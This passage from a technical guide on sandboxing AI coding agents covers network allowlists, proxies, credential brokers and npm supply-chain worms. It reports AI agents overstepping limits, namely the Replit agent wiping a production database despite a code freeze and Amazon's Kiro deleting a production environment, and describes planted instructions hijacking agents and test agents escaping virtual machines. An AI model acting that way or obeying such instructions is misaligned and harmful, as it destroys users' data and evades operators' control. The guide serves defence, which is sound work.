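| Sandbox the whole code editor and all it starts | Recommended | Attacks through add-ons that a sandbox for commands misses |
| Use a separate kernel | Recommended | Escapes through kernel flaws |
| Ask again each time an action would break the limits | Recommended | Reuse of an old approval by an attacker |
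| Supply only the secrets a task needs | Recommended | Theft of all the others |
| Rebuild the sandbox regularly | Recommended | A build-up of old secrets and code |

The team chose this ranking because the mandatory controls stop the simple attacks it has seen in practice. If the network is open, an attacker who has misled the agent can take data without any further exploit, but needs one to escape through the kernel. Dartmouth's advice to its developers, *Securing Agentic Workflows*, adopts the same three controls and lists the network first.

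The team's later tests support the emphasis on the network, though it gives no counts or success rates. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of attacks on several agents, most of them connected to a chat service. The agents the team broke into typically obeyed anyone on the internal network, ran arbitrary code, had no limits on outgoing connections or held secrets in plain text. Where network limits applied, the testers could not connect directly to the machine and had to work through the agent, which slowed them down and made their attacks less reliable.

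This second post also ranks the controls differently, putting control over who may use the agent first, a sandbox second and network limits third. The team accepts Docker as the sandbox if it is properly hardened, so it still cares less about the kind of isolation than about having some. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why network limits need a sandbox around them. A hijacked agent could send away any key it can read if its network access were not limited, and without limits on files it could alter the system to regain that access.

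The same controls would have prevented some accidents. In a recreation of the Replit incident, agents connected to a production database wiped it by running the tests. A network rule that allowed connections only to the temporary database would have prevented this. Running the agents on a separate kernel would not have helped if they could still connect to the production database.

### Three ways to limit connections

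The simplest limit is to give the sandbox no network access, as Docker's `--network none` setting does. The code then has no connection to misuse unless it escapes the sandbox.

If the code needs some network access, its traffic usually goes through a proxy, a program that receives connection requests and forwards the ones its rules allow. Many tools read the proxy's address from an environment variable, a named setting that a program inherits when it starts. A program can ignore this variable and connect directly, so the operator also has to block direct connections to enforce the rules.

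The commands below show the difference in Docker. They assume a proxy already runs in a container called `proxy` on an ordinary network called `outside`.

```bash
# Asks programs to use the proxy but leaves the direct route open
docker run --rm --network outside \
  --env HTTPS_PROXY=http://proxy:3128 build-tools ./build-and-test.sh

# Makes the proxy the only route to the internet
docker network create --internal sealed
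docker network connect sealed proxy
docker run --rm --network sealed \
  --env HTTPS_PROXY=http://proxy:3128 build-tools ./build-and-test.sh
```

A well-behaved package manager works the same way in both cases. A hostile date package that ignores the variable reaches the internet in the first case and gets an error in the second.

TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a public scale for such differences, the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy. A sandbox scores 0 if it enforces nothing, 1 if it relies on a proxy that programs can ignore, 2 if the code can't bypass the control but an operator could reconfigure it, 3 if the limit is set irreversibly in the kernel, and 4 if it has no network device. The scale is useful for asking a vendor precise questions, but its published scores for 26 products are weaker evidence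 because nearly all come from documentation instead of tests.

Claude Code's local sandbox, which users have to turn on, removes the direct route to the network. According to Anthropic, a sandboxed command on Linux runs in a network namespace with no outside connection, and its only way out is a proxy outside the sandbox. The list of allowed domains starts empty, and by default Claude Code asks the user about each new one.

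However, tools that ignore the proxy setting can't connect even to an allowed address. These include most database drivers and plain `ssh`, a common tool for logging in to other machines. Anthropic's documentation suggests running such a command outside the sandbox, where it has the user's full access to files and the network. If the payment company did that for its whole test suite, the date package would have that access too. Starting the test database inside the sandbox is safer, because a command there can reach servers it started itself.

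Claude Code's network rules also cover only shell commands. Its built-in tool for fetching web pages follows separate permission rules. Local MCP servers, which are programs that give an agent extra tools, run with the user's full access.

### What a proxy can check

A web request includes a domain (the server), a path (a page or file on that server) and a method (the action, such as GET to retrieve data or POST to send it). A proxy can filter on any of these that it can read.

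Copilot's firewall accepts two kinds of rule, according to GitHub. A domain rule also allows the domain's subdomains, while a URL rule allows only the URL's path and the paths below it. The payment company could use a URL rule to allow one project's downloads without allowing the whole site.

Codex can restrict requests to GET and two other methods that do not normally send data. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes an attack this would stop, in which a bug report includes a script that uploads the latest commit message to a stranger's server. The restriction makes leaks harder but not impossible, because the address in a GET request can carry data. It can also break legitimate work, such as downloading code with Git, which normally uses POST for downloads over HTTPS.

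Encryption hides a request's path and method from the proxy, leaving visible only the domain that the program declares. By default, Claude Code's proxy allows or blocks connections based on that domain. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to declare an allowed domain and connect to a different one.

A stricter proxy decrypts the traffic. It presents its own certificate to the program, reads the request, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real server. Programs in the sandbox must trust that certificate, and some will reject it. The proxy can also read every password that passes through it, which makes it a valuable target for attackers. Claude Code's experimental decryption feature inserts credentials but does not filter content. To inspect requests, a company has to supply its own proxy, and Claude Code's domain rules do not apply to the traffic sent there.

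Programs can also leak data through name lookups. Before a program can connect to a domain, a resolver has to translate the name into a numeric address. If the resolver has no stored answer, it queries a server chosen by the domain's owner. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore receive data hidden in the names that a program looks up, even if a firewall blocks the connection that would follow. NVIDIA recommends restricting lookups to trusted resolvers. This helps only if they block lookups of names outside the allowlist, since a resolver that forwards every query also forwards the hidden data.

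Claude Code's proxy checks a hostname against its rules, then looks it up and refuses the connection if it resolves only to local addresses. These include the user's own machine and the address where cloud servers can obtain credentials. Versions before 2.1.284 did not check the resolved addresses, so the owner of an allowed hostname could point it to any address.

### The defaults in Codex and Copilot

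Codex's cloud agent is offline by default. A project's owner can turn on internet access and either allow every domain, start from an empty allowlist or use a preset called "Common dependencies". The preset contains about 70 domains, including github.com and google.com as well as package registries. An owner who uses it to install one date package allows access to far more domains than the task needs.

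Copilot's agent starts with more access than Codex's. Copilot's firewall is on by default, but so is a recommended allowlist of package registries, container registries and sources of operating system packages. With default settings, Copilot's agent could install the new date package, but Codex's could not.

GitHub says this firewall is not a comprehensive security solution. It doesn't cover MCP servers or the project's setup steps, and sophisticated attacks may bypass it. So after the merge, the new date package could run in the setup steps without a firewall, much as it could in Codex's setup script.

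Prasakis tested five microVM sandboxes for Apple computers, and four let the user write an allowlist. The fifth, his own SideKernel, has only a switch that blocks everything except Claude's service, which the agent needs to work. Only Docker Sandboxes showed the user which domains the code had contacted. Without such a record, a developer can hardly tell which allowlist entries are still necessary.

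Allowlists also tend to grow as people approve exceptions. NVIDIA's team wants a fresh decision every time, because an attacker can exploit an approval that a user once gave for a good reason. Claude Code lets the user allow a domain for the session or for all future ones. In its automatic mode, it can allow a domain for a single command after a second model reviews the request. This limits how long the domain is accessible, but it relies on a model's judgement, and NVIDIA's testers regularly defeated controls of that kind.

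### Why an allowed destination is still a risk

An allowlist limits where data can go but doesn't control what happens to it there. Anyone can open a GitHub account and upload files, so a rule that allows the whole site also allows uploads to an attacker's account. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA NemoClaw Research Highlights AI Sandbox Exfiltration Risks* reports that researchers showed secrets could leave an NVIDIA product through approved services such as GitHub and npm, without any conventional software flaw. Limiting the rule to one project's path would help, but only if the proxy can read the path.

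An allowed site can also send back something harmful. Blocking uploads does not stop an approved registry from delivering a malicious package or planted instructions.

The allowed service may also have flaws of its own. Metz's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* traces the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face to a test of OpenAI's models. After the breach, OpenAI reduced the connections out of its training and testing environments but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that when OpenAI set AI agents to attack the remaining services, the agents found flaws in almost every one and gained limited internet access through them.

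OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states the resulting rule that the company's most advanced models must be trained without live internet access. The rule covers models whose behaviour OpenAI does not yet trust, so it doesn't show that a released coding agent must work offline. The result about the services applies more widely, because every address on the payment company's list leads to software that may have flaws, and a list of 70 addresses leads to more such software than a list of two.

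OpenAI's experience also weakens the claim that isolation is secondary. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI's testing agents also found ways out of the virtual machines. Code that reaches the host can get around any network rule the host enforces. OpenAI therefore also cuts off the entire cluster at its edge, and NVIDIA's team recommends enforcing the limits at every network boundary, with controls the agent can't change. The payment company could do this with a second firewall on separate equipment.

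Secrets can leak without passing through the firewall. When network limits stopped NVIDIA's testers from taking credentials directly, they often persuaded the agent to reveal them in the chat. A coding agent can also put a secret in its diff or pull request description, which anyone can read if the project is public. The only reliable way to prevent this is to keep secrets out of the sandbox, for example with a credential broker.

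### Working offline, and what it costs

Supporters of strict limits reply that a coding agent rarely needs the live internet. The compiler, existing packages and tests are in place when setup ends, so most of the date fix can proceed offline. Only the new package is missing, and a developer could add it to Codex's setup script.

A company with many such requests could run a mirror, a server on its own network with copies of packages. A fixed mirror contains only approved versions, and the sandbox can download from it but not upload to it. NVIDIA similarly advises allowing installation only from validated registries and blocking packages from arbitrary web addresses by default. Some mirrors instead fetch anything they lack from the public registry. This is more convenient, but it lets in packages that strangers have only just published, and it sends the requested names outside the company's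 network.

A fixed mirror can have flaws too, though the company can patch and monitor one server more easily than 70 outside sites. The mirror also doesn't make a package safe, since an approved version may still be malicious.

Agents also use the web for reading. OpenAI built an "offline world" of saved and indexed web pages for models to practise browsing, and says that live access is unnecessary for training and most evaluation. A company could save the documentation for its own packages in the same way. Saved pages won't help an agent test a connection to a bank's live service or look up a security flaw announced that day.

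There is much less evidence on the expense and delay these limits cause. OpenAI says that tightening its research environments brought "great cost and delays". In August 2026 a significant number of its training and evaluation jobs were still waiting for upgraded environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). But OpenAI was also strengthening isolation and removing privileges at the time, and its research clusters are very different from a container that tests a date parser.

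For ordinary coding, a simple estimate shows which numbers matter. If a share *p* of tasks needs something that setup did not supply, and a mirror has it in a share *m* of those cases, then the share of tasks that get stuck is

*p* × (1 − *m*)

As an invented example, if 10% of tasks needed something extra and the mirror had it 80% of the time, 2% of tasks would get stuck, compared with 10% without a mirror. A developer could rerun a stuck task with one more domain open, which would turn many of the failures into delays.

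Counting completed tasks could still understate the harm from blocking packages. An agent that can't install the date package may write its own table of regional formats and finish the task. If the tests cover only British dates, they would miss a mistake in the Hungarian format.

GitHub could produce a first estimate from data it already collects. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request, giving the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. GitHub could report how many tasks triggered such a warning and how often people merged those pull requests anyway. That would not be a fair experiment, because harder tasks probably need the network more often.

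A proper test would give the same agent the same real tasks under four settings: open internet, a common allowlist, a fixed mirror and no network. Researchers would measure how many changes passed tests the agent had not seen, how long the work took and how often the agent needed a person's approval. Reviewers would also judge code quality without knowing which setting was used.

To measure the benefit, the researchers would put a fake secret in each sandbox and give skilled attackers equal time to extract it with planted instructions and hostile packages. They would test every network setting in both a hardened container and a microVM. If the secret escaped much less often from a container with a fixed mirror than from a microVM with open internet, the network-first view would be right about theft. The result could differ on a machine shared with other customers, so the researchers should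 also put a second fake secret in a neighbouring sandbox and count how often the attackers reach it.

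## Keeping credentials away from code in a sandbox

A credential is data that a service accepts as proof of permission, such as a password, an API key (a password for programs) or a token, which usually expires. The service normally can't tell whether the developer or a hostile package sent the credential. If the date fix runs in a flawless microVM that holds the password to the payment company's live database and is allowed to connect to it, any code inside can delete every payment without escaping the microVM.

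The security company BeyondTrust demonstrated a version of this problem in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which can run agents' code in Firecracker microVMs. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials*, two flaws in a helper that installs packages let a crafted package name run commands in the sandbox. The researchers used this to read temporary credentials for other Amazon services without breaking Firecracker's isolation. The damage an attacker could do depended on the permissions the customer had attached to the sandbox, and the activity could look legitimate in Amazon's logs. Amazon's first fix was incomplete, and version 1.18.1 of the software closed the second flaw. BeyondTrust advises customers to attach no permissions if the code doesn't need Amazon's services.

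### Where secrets turn up

Code in a sandbox can often find secrets that nobody meant to give it.

| Place | What the code may find |
|---|---|
| Environment variables | Keys meant for one program, which every program it starts inherits |
| The project folder | Passwords in settings files, test data or old versions of the code |
| Package-manager settings | A token for a private package store |
| A cloud metadata address | Temporary credentials that the cloud provider gives to programs on the server |
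| The agent's own settings | The key or login for its language model |

Attackers know where developers usually keep credentials. OSV's *MAL-2026-12055* (2026) describes an npm package whose install script looked for SSH keys, npm settings and a fixed list of environment variables, including tokens for npm, GitHub and Amazon. The script sent the results to the messaging service Telegram in a GET request. A rule that allowed only GET requests would not have blocked this request, but a short list of allowed domains would have.

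The malware in a 2025 npm attack called s1ngularity looked for a coding agent on the victim's machine and used it to search for secrets, according to Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories*. AI-assisted commits also leaked secrets at more than twice the rate of commits by people alone in 2025, according to the security company GitGuardian, which found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits that year. These figures come from @IT's *「本番データベースが消えた」だけじゃない、AIコーディングエージェントがやらかした暴走“6選* (2026), a Japanese summary of Docker's research.

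### Supplying no secret, or removing it in time

The safest sandbox contains no secrets. The date fix hardly needs any, because the parser works on text and the tests can use a temporary database with a throwaway password. But the agent still has to reach its language model. For developers who host their own sandboxes, OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends a separate key that can only connect the sandbox to OpenAI's service. Code in the sandbox can read this key, but the application's main key, which can run the model, stays outside.

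Some projects also need a secret to install packages from a private registry. OpenAI removes these secrets from Codex's cloud containers before the agent starts, so an instruction hidden in a bug report can't make the agent reveal them unless the setup script left a copy on disk.

Install scripts run during Codex's setup, when both the secrets and the internet connection are available. A package's install script normally inherits the setup script's environment variables, so it can probably read secrets that the agent can't and send them to an outside server before the agent starts. This is inferred from how Linux starts programs, not from a known attack on Codex.

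A project that uses npm could reduce this risk by splitting the installation in two:

```bash
# In the setup script, with secrets and internet access: download only
npm ci --ignore-scripts

# In the agent's session, with neither: run the install scripts
npm rebuild
```

Some packages' install scripts download more files, so the second command would fail for them without a connection. The developer could allow exceptions for packages the team already trusts. Deleting the environment variable between two commands in the setup script is weaker protection, because Linux may still let the same user's other programs read the variables the script started with.

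### Narrow tokens and short-lived ones

Some agents need authority to act outside the sandbox, such as pushing code to GitHub to open a pull request. GitHub limits Copilot to pushing to one branch and prevents it from running `git push` or other Git commands directly. The project's branch protection rules also apply. A hijacked Copilot could still push a harmful change to its branch, but it could not merge the change.

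Other services let the developer choose the permissions. LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, describes a proxy in *Sandbox auth proxy* that can give a sandbox either the permissions of whoever started it or an explicit list. Inheriting permissions is easier to set up, but it gives a small task like the date fix much more authority than it needs.

Giving credentials a short lifetime protects less than giving them narrow permissions. Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University published 300 container images containing decoy keys, according to Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026). In the first round of 100 images, bots tried half of the Amazon keys within 51 seconds and all of them within 15 minutes, so a one-hour expiry would not have protected any of those keys.

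Restricted permissions worked better. The bots emptied the accounts behind unrestricted OpenAI and Anthropic keys, but nobody used a restricted key to run a model. These images were public, so the timings may not apply to a key stolen from a private sandbox. But a hostile package inside the sandbox can use a key immediately, before it expires. Short lifetimes are more useful for secrets that someone finds much later in a log or cache.

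### How a credential broker works

A credential broker is a service outside the sandbox that adds secrets to approved requests. Suppose the agent has finished the date fix in Docker Sandboxes and wants to open a pull request. Based on Docker's *Manage credentials*, the request would go through these steps:

1. Before the task, the developer stores a GitHub token on the host.
2. In the sandbox, the agent's GitHub tool finds a placeholder where it expects the token. It sends a request with the placeholder to `api.github.com`.
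3. A proxy on the host intercepts the request and checks whether the sandbox's configuration links that domain to a stored credential.
4. The proxy looks up the token, writes it over the placeholder and forwards the request.
5. GitHub checks the token and opens the pull request. Its reply returns to the agent through the proxy.

The token never enters the sandbox, so the date package can't copy it and the agent can't accidentally put it in the diff. But the package can still send its own requests to GitHub. If it tries to merge the pull request, the proxy adds the token as before, and the merge succeeds if the token allows merging. A broker prevents theft of the token, but code in the sandbox can still misuse the token's permissions through any request the broker approves.

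The token's permissions therefore still matter. Docker suggests supplying the token the developer already uses with GitHub's command-line tool. That token typically allows changes to all the developer's repositories, but the date fix needs access to only one. A separate token for that repository would limit the damage, especially if its rules also required another person to approve each merge.

The broker could also refuse some requests, but it would have to interpret their contents. GitHub's GraphQL interface accepts requests to open and to merge a pull request at the same address and with the same method, so a rule based only on address and method can't distinguish them. Cloudflare's Dynamic Workers can also act as a broker for web requests, but Varda and colleagues prefer purpose-built functions because of this difficulty. For the date fix, one function could accept a title and a diff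 and always open a pull request in the company's repository, with no option to merge.

Docker treats SSH keys similarly. Code in the sandbox can use a program on the host to sign with the key, but can't read or copy the key. While the sandbox is running, hostile code can therefore log in to any server that accepts the key and that the network rules allow.

Brokers don't cover every secret. Most database drivers don't use web requests, so a broker that edits web requests can't add a database password. Docker also lets an agent's configuration opt out of the placeholder for some logins, which puts the real token in the sandbox. OpenAI's hosted sandboxes can keep secrets in an outside vault, but code can read any secret the developer puts in an ordinary environment variable. These sandboxes allow outgoing connections by default, so a hostile package could send that secret out immediately.

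### When the broker sends a key to the wrong place

Docker fixed a flaw in this broker, CVE-2026-136998, on 30 November 2026. Peyton Kennedy, who found the flaw, published Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* the same day. The flaw involves kits, packaged agent configurations that developers can download from other people. A kit lists the services it uses and the domains that should receive each key. The first time a developer runs a third-party kit, Docker Sandboxes asks for approval and records the approved domains.

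The proxy used that record only to check that the developer had approved a key for the service, then sent the key to whatever domains the current version of the kit named, according to The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026). A kit could therefore request an Anthropic key for Anthropic's own domain, get approval, and redirect the key in a later update without the developer seeing a new approval request.

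The microVM stayed intact. The network allowlist did not help either, because the updated kit could add its own server to the list without asking. The log showed an allowed connection but did not record that the proxy had added a key. Deleting the sandbox did not delete the approval, so a new sandbox had the same problem.

Kennedy demonstrated the flaw with a dummy Anthropic key and a test server on his own machine, and nobody has reported an attack that used it. According to PCQuest, 13 services, including OpenAI and GitHub, share the affected code. Kennedy scores the flaw 6.9 out of 10 on the newest version of the standard severity scale, and Docker scores it 5.6. They disagree about whether to count harm to the account behind a stolen key, the harm that would matter most to the payment company.

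The flaw affected versions from 0.43.0, released on 15 September, until version 0.55.0 began to enforce the approved domains. Upgrading doesn't disable a stolen key, so developers who used a third-party kit they no longer trust should also replace their keys. Kits in Docker's older format can still receive the credentials they declare without an approval record.

By default, Docker makes a stored secret available to every new sandbox on the machine. A developer can limit it to one:

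```bash
# For every new sandbox on this machine
sbx secret set github

# Only for the sandbox called date-fix
sbx secret set github --sandbox date-fix
```

The sandbox provider Daytona had a different leak. When a user sent a request to a sandbox, the company's proxy also passed along the credential that proved who the user was. Code in the sandbox could steal it and do anything that user could do through Daytona's API, including reaching the organisation's other sandboxes. Daytona (2026) acknowledges that the theft would have looked like ordinary activity in its logs. The company fixed the flaw within five hours of it being reported by removing the credential from requests before they reach the sandbox.

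### Agents with access to production

In the Replit incident of July 2025, the agent had permission to change the production database. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, had been building a product with the agent for nine days and had declared a code freeze, a temporary ban on changes to the software. The agent still wiped the database, including more than 1,200 records about executives. According to @IT, Lemkin had told it 11 times in capital letters not to make changes, but the agent selected recreating the tables as the best way to fix a bug in the database's structure.

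A broker would not have prevented this, because the agent could have sent the same destructive commands without knowing the password. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones. The later reconstruction by Wang, Alam and colleagues supports that choice.

Amazon had a similar accident in December 2025. An engineer asked Kiro, the company's coding agent, to fix a minor bug in a tool that shows customers their cloud costs. Kiro had an operator's permissions, and it deleted the whole production environment to rebuild it. The tool was down for 13 hours in Amazon's China region. Amazon blamed user error, not AI, while Docker says this is only part of the story. Both can be right, since a person gave the agent more authority than a minor bug required and the agent made a bad decision with it. Amazon now requires another person to review production changes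 made by AI.

Docker also says this accident contributed to later outages, which by one estimate had lost Amazon 6.3 million orders by March 2026. This is weaker evidence about agents' permissions, because the link is Docker's interpretation and Docker sells sandboxes as a remedy.

### Testing without production access

Developers who give an agent real access can argue that tests are useful only if they resemble production. The payment company's bank may reject a date that a simplified copy of the bank's service accepts, and the live database may contain formats from an old import that nobody remembers. The company can avoid most of the risk of real access and still run realistic tests, but each substitute omits something present in production.

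A fake service is a program that imitates the bank's replies. The agent can send it any payment without moving money, but the fake replies the way its author assumes the bank would. If the agent writes both the parser and the fake, and puts the month before the day in both, the tests will pass even if the bank puts the day first. A test account run by the bank is better where one exists, because the replies come from the bank's own software. The account needs its own credential, which should not work for real payments.

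A masked copy of the database keeps the structure and replaces customers' names and account numbers with invented ones. Masking can also remove the problem the developer wants to reproduce. For example, if the masking tool rewrites every date in a standard format, a bug caused by an ambiguous date such as 03/04/2026 may no longer appear. If the tool leaves the exact times and amounts of payments, someone might still identify a customer from them. The copy therefore needs protection too, including limits on outgoing connections.

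With a read-only account, the agent could look for unusual dates in the live data without being able to change or delete them. But it could still copy every record the account can see, and a badly written search could slow the service for customers. The company could instead give the account access to only a separate copy of the date column. The agent also can't use a read-only account to test the code that records a payment, because that code has to write to a database. A temporary database with invented payments is safer for that test.

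A few tests may still need the bank's live service. The company could run those in CI after a person has read the change, using a credential that can move only a small amount of money from the company's own account.

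## Dependencies, build scripts and configuration files that leave with the change

Even if the sandbox for the date fix holds no secrets, lets no data out, and disappears when the task ends, the change remains. Other machines then install the same package and run the same build script. Those machines usually have more access than the sandbox had: a colleague's laptop holds her keys, CI may hold a token for publishing software, and the payment service can reach the customer database.

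A clean run in the sandbox is weak evidence that these later runs will be safe, because malware can be written to act after a delay. Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) describes 19 npm packages that imitated popular tools and ran when a program imported them. They stole some keys within seconds but started a deeper search only after 48 to 96 hours, when most agents' sandboxes would be gone. On CI machines, they started the deeper search without this delay.

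Agents don't often add packages. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found a new dependency in 1.3% of 26,760 agent-written pull requests. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) counted 53,277 dependency changes, including additions, removals and version changes, in 33,596 agent-written pull requests. Agents chose versions with known vulnerabilities in 2.5% of cases, compared with 1.6% for people, and a patched version usually already existed.

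### Packages that models make up

A model can also name a package that doesn't exist. To measure how often this happens, Spracklen and colleagues gave 16 models about 40,000 programming questions in a study for the 2025 USENIX Security conference. Roughly half the questions came from Stack Overflow and half were written by a language model. The models produced 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Of about 2.23 million packages named in them, 440,445 did not exist, according to Mynavi News' *AIが「存在しないパッケージ」を推薦、20万種類超を確認 新たな攻撃の入口に* (2026). The average share of nonexistent packages was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are now mainly of historical interest.

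In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), Churilov put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. He checked the names against the live registries and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions were invented. The best model in 2024 had a rate of 3.6%, so the best result has barely improved. The gap between open and commercial models has closed, at least among the strongest. Very small models remain much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters invented 39% of the packages it named.

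Churilov's models answered from memory, while a coding agent can look a package up or try to install it. If the name doesn't exist, the installation fails and the agent can correct itself. But an attacker who learns which names models tend to invent can publish malware under one of them, and the installation then succeeds. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. It is easy to do because anyone with an email address can publish on npm or PyPI, and neither registry reviews a new user's first upload. There were 104 names that all five of Churilov's models invented, so a single malicious package could affect users of several companies' models.

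So far, few attackers seem to have tried registering the package names that models invent. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 had been registered about six months later, and Churilov found evidence of malware in one. He did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and researchers sometimes register such names to keep attackers from using them. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

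An invented package name can spread without any further mistake by a model. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen found 237 GitHub repositories whose instructions told agents to install "react-codeshift", a package nobody had published. A model had apparently blended the names of two real tools, and people then copied the instruction file. Eriksen published an empty package under the name in January 2026, and downloads began, some of them by agents.

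Models invent the names of repositories and skills too. The Hacker News' *New HalluSquatting Attack Could Trick AI Coding Assistants Into Installing Botnet Malware* (2026) reports that, in tests, assistants used the same wrong name in up to 85% of requests for a repository and up to 100% of requests for a skill. The researchers put instructions under such names and got several assistants, including GitHub Copilot and Cursor, to run their code. Checking package names would miss this attack because the agent fetches text and follows it.

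### A worm in real packages

Attackers have done more damage through packages that people already trust. In September 2025, a worm (malware that copies itself) called Shai-Hulud compromised over 500 npm packages, according to CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025). The group behind it published the worm's source code in May 2026, as ITPro's *‘Shai-Hulud: Here We Go Again’* reports, and new variants followed. ChainDrop, from August 2026, is among the best documented.

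Datadog Security Labs' *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026) reconstructs the attack on keyv, a library for storing data such as cached results, on the morning of 4 August. Someone had taken over the GitHub account of its maintainer. The first malicious edit is dated 09:02 UTC. Six minutes later, a comment from the same account warned people not to merge or publish anything until someone had investigated, but the project's release system still published the compromised version at 09:35.

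During installation, npm ran a small script from the package before any program had imported the package. The script started a second, much larger program. Outside CI, this program detached itself so that it could keep running after the installation finished. It searched the disk for SSH keys, cloud logins, cryptocurrency wallets and the credentials of AI assistants. It copied every environment variable and, where it had enough access, read secrets from cloud stores and from the memory of CI machines. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a server whose address it looked up on the Ethereum blockchain. If that failed, it could use a stolen GitHub token to upload the data to a new public repository.

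The worm spread through stolen npm tokens. If a token could publish without a second login step, the worm added itself to the packages the token's owner controlled and released them under new version numbers. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) counts 444 poisoned packages and 2,212 versions in under four hours. ITPro gives the same number of packages but 1,381 versions, and the counts were still changing as researchers published them.

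Few victims had chosen keyv themselves. *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (Marinho, 2026) traces a common route through ESLint, a widely used style checker for JavaScript, which depends on keyv through two other packages. A payment company could easily have installed keyv this way without ever having heard of it.

Marinho also writes that the worm left a background program that tried the stolen GitHub token every minute. If GitHub rejected the token, as it would once the owner revoked it, the program ran a command supplied by the attacker. He therefore advises disconnecting the machine from the network, then removing the malware, and only then revoking credentials.

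Datadog's analysis makes it possible to estimate what different sandbox settings would have done if an agent had installed the poisoned keyv.

| Setting | Likely effect on ChainDrop |
|---|---|
| No network access | Stolen data could not leave, and the worm could not spread |
| An allowlist that includes GitHub | Blocks the main server but leaves the fallback open if the worm finds a suitable token |
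| No secrets in the sandbox | Leaves little to steal and no token for publishing |
| Deletion after the task | Ends the background program but recovers no stolen data |
| A separate kernel | Protects the host's files, though the worm never needed a kernel flaw |

None of these settings would have protected other machines. If the agent had updated the project's packages that morning, its change would have listed the poisoned version, and every laptop and CI machine that accepted the change could have installed it.

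### Files that trusted tools run automatically

ChainDrop could also reach developers who installed nothing. If it had the right GitHub access, it added files to as many as 50 branches of a repository. One file configured Visual Studio Code, a popular editor, to run the worm when someone opened the folder. Another configured Claude Code to run it at the start of a session. Marinho points out that this could catch a security engineer who had copied the repository to investigate the attack, or an agent that opened the folder to inspect it.

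Configuration files can automate routine work. For example, an editor task can start a compiler, and a hook (a command that a tool runs at a set moment) can format code after each edit. These files are dangerous in an agent's change because the tool that reads them often runs outside the sandbox with the developer's access. Suppose a planted instruction makes the payment company's agent add a hook while it fixes the date parser. The hook does nothing in the sandbox but runs on the laptop of each colleague who opens the project with the same tool.

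This is why NVIDIA's ban on writing to configuration files applies even inside the project folder. The rule covers hooks, skills, instruction files and the settings that start MCP servers. It is stricter than NVIDIA's rule for most other files because the user can't approve an exception. The user has to make the edit by hand, so a tired developer can't just click to approve it.

The rule rarely gets in the way, since a date fix doesn't require changes to an editor's settings, but it has two gaps. ChainDrop planted its files through GitHub, so restricting writes to the local disk would not have stopped it. The agent also has to edit some files that run automatically. It has to change the build script to finish the fix, and in a JavaScript project it has to list the new package in `package.json`, which can also contain commands.

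The harm those files can do depends on what the machine that runs them next can access. By default, GitHub holds CI workflows on Copilot's pull requests until a person starts them, which gives that person a chance to check the files first. The developer who asked for the fix can't give the pull request its required approval, but can apparently start the workflows, since the rule for starting them mentions only write access. One click lets the build script, the tests and any install scripts run, so someone who checks only the workflow files first could miss a harmful edit in the others.

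Attackers have published malicious packages through other projects that lacked such a hold. In August 2026, according to SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again*, any GitHub user could start one npm project's release process by commenting on their own pull request. The process installed dependencies for that unreviewed code while it had permission to publish, and an attacker used this to release ten malicious versions. Three months earlier, attackers exploited unsafe workflows at TanStack, which makes tools for web developers, to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026).

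The TanStack attack also hit Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found that the intruders got into the company's GitHub environment but not into customers' production systems.

An approval also proves only that somebody used an authorised account. LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to language models, required two engineers to release a new version. In October 2026 an attacker stole tokens from two of them and used one to start a release and the other to approve it, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*. Earlier that week, the project had relaxed a stricter rule that required approval from an account locked to one device.

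### What the defences for packages prove

Developers can check a package in several ways before it reaches a laptop or CI, but each check tests something narrower than whether the package is safe.

| Defence | What it proves | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lockfile with hashes | This is the same file the agent's machine chose | A package that was already malicious |
| Waiting period | The version has been public for some days without being withdrawn | Malware that stays hidden for longer |
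| Install scripts turned off | Installation did not run the package's scripts | Code that runs on import |
| Private mirror | The file came from the company's own store | Malware the company stored without checking |
| Known-malware check | Nobody had reported the version when the check ran | New malware |
| Signed provenance | A particular workflow built the package from particular source code | Malicious source code |
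| Rebuild from source | The published package matches its source | Malicious source code |

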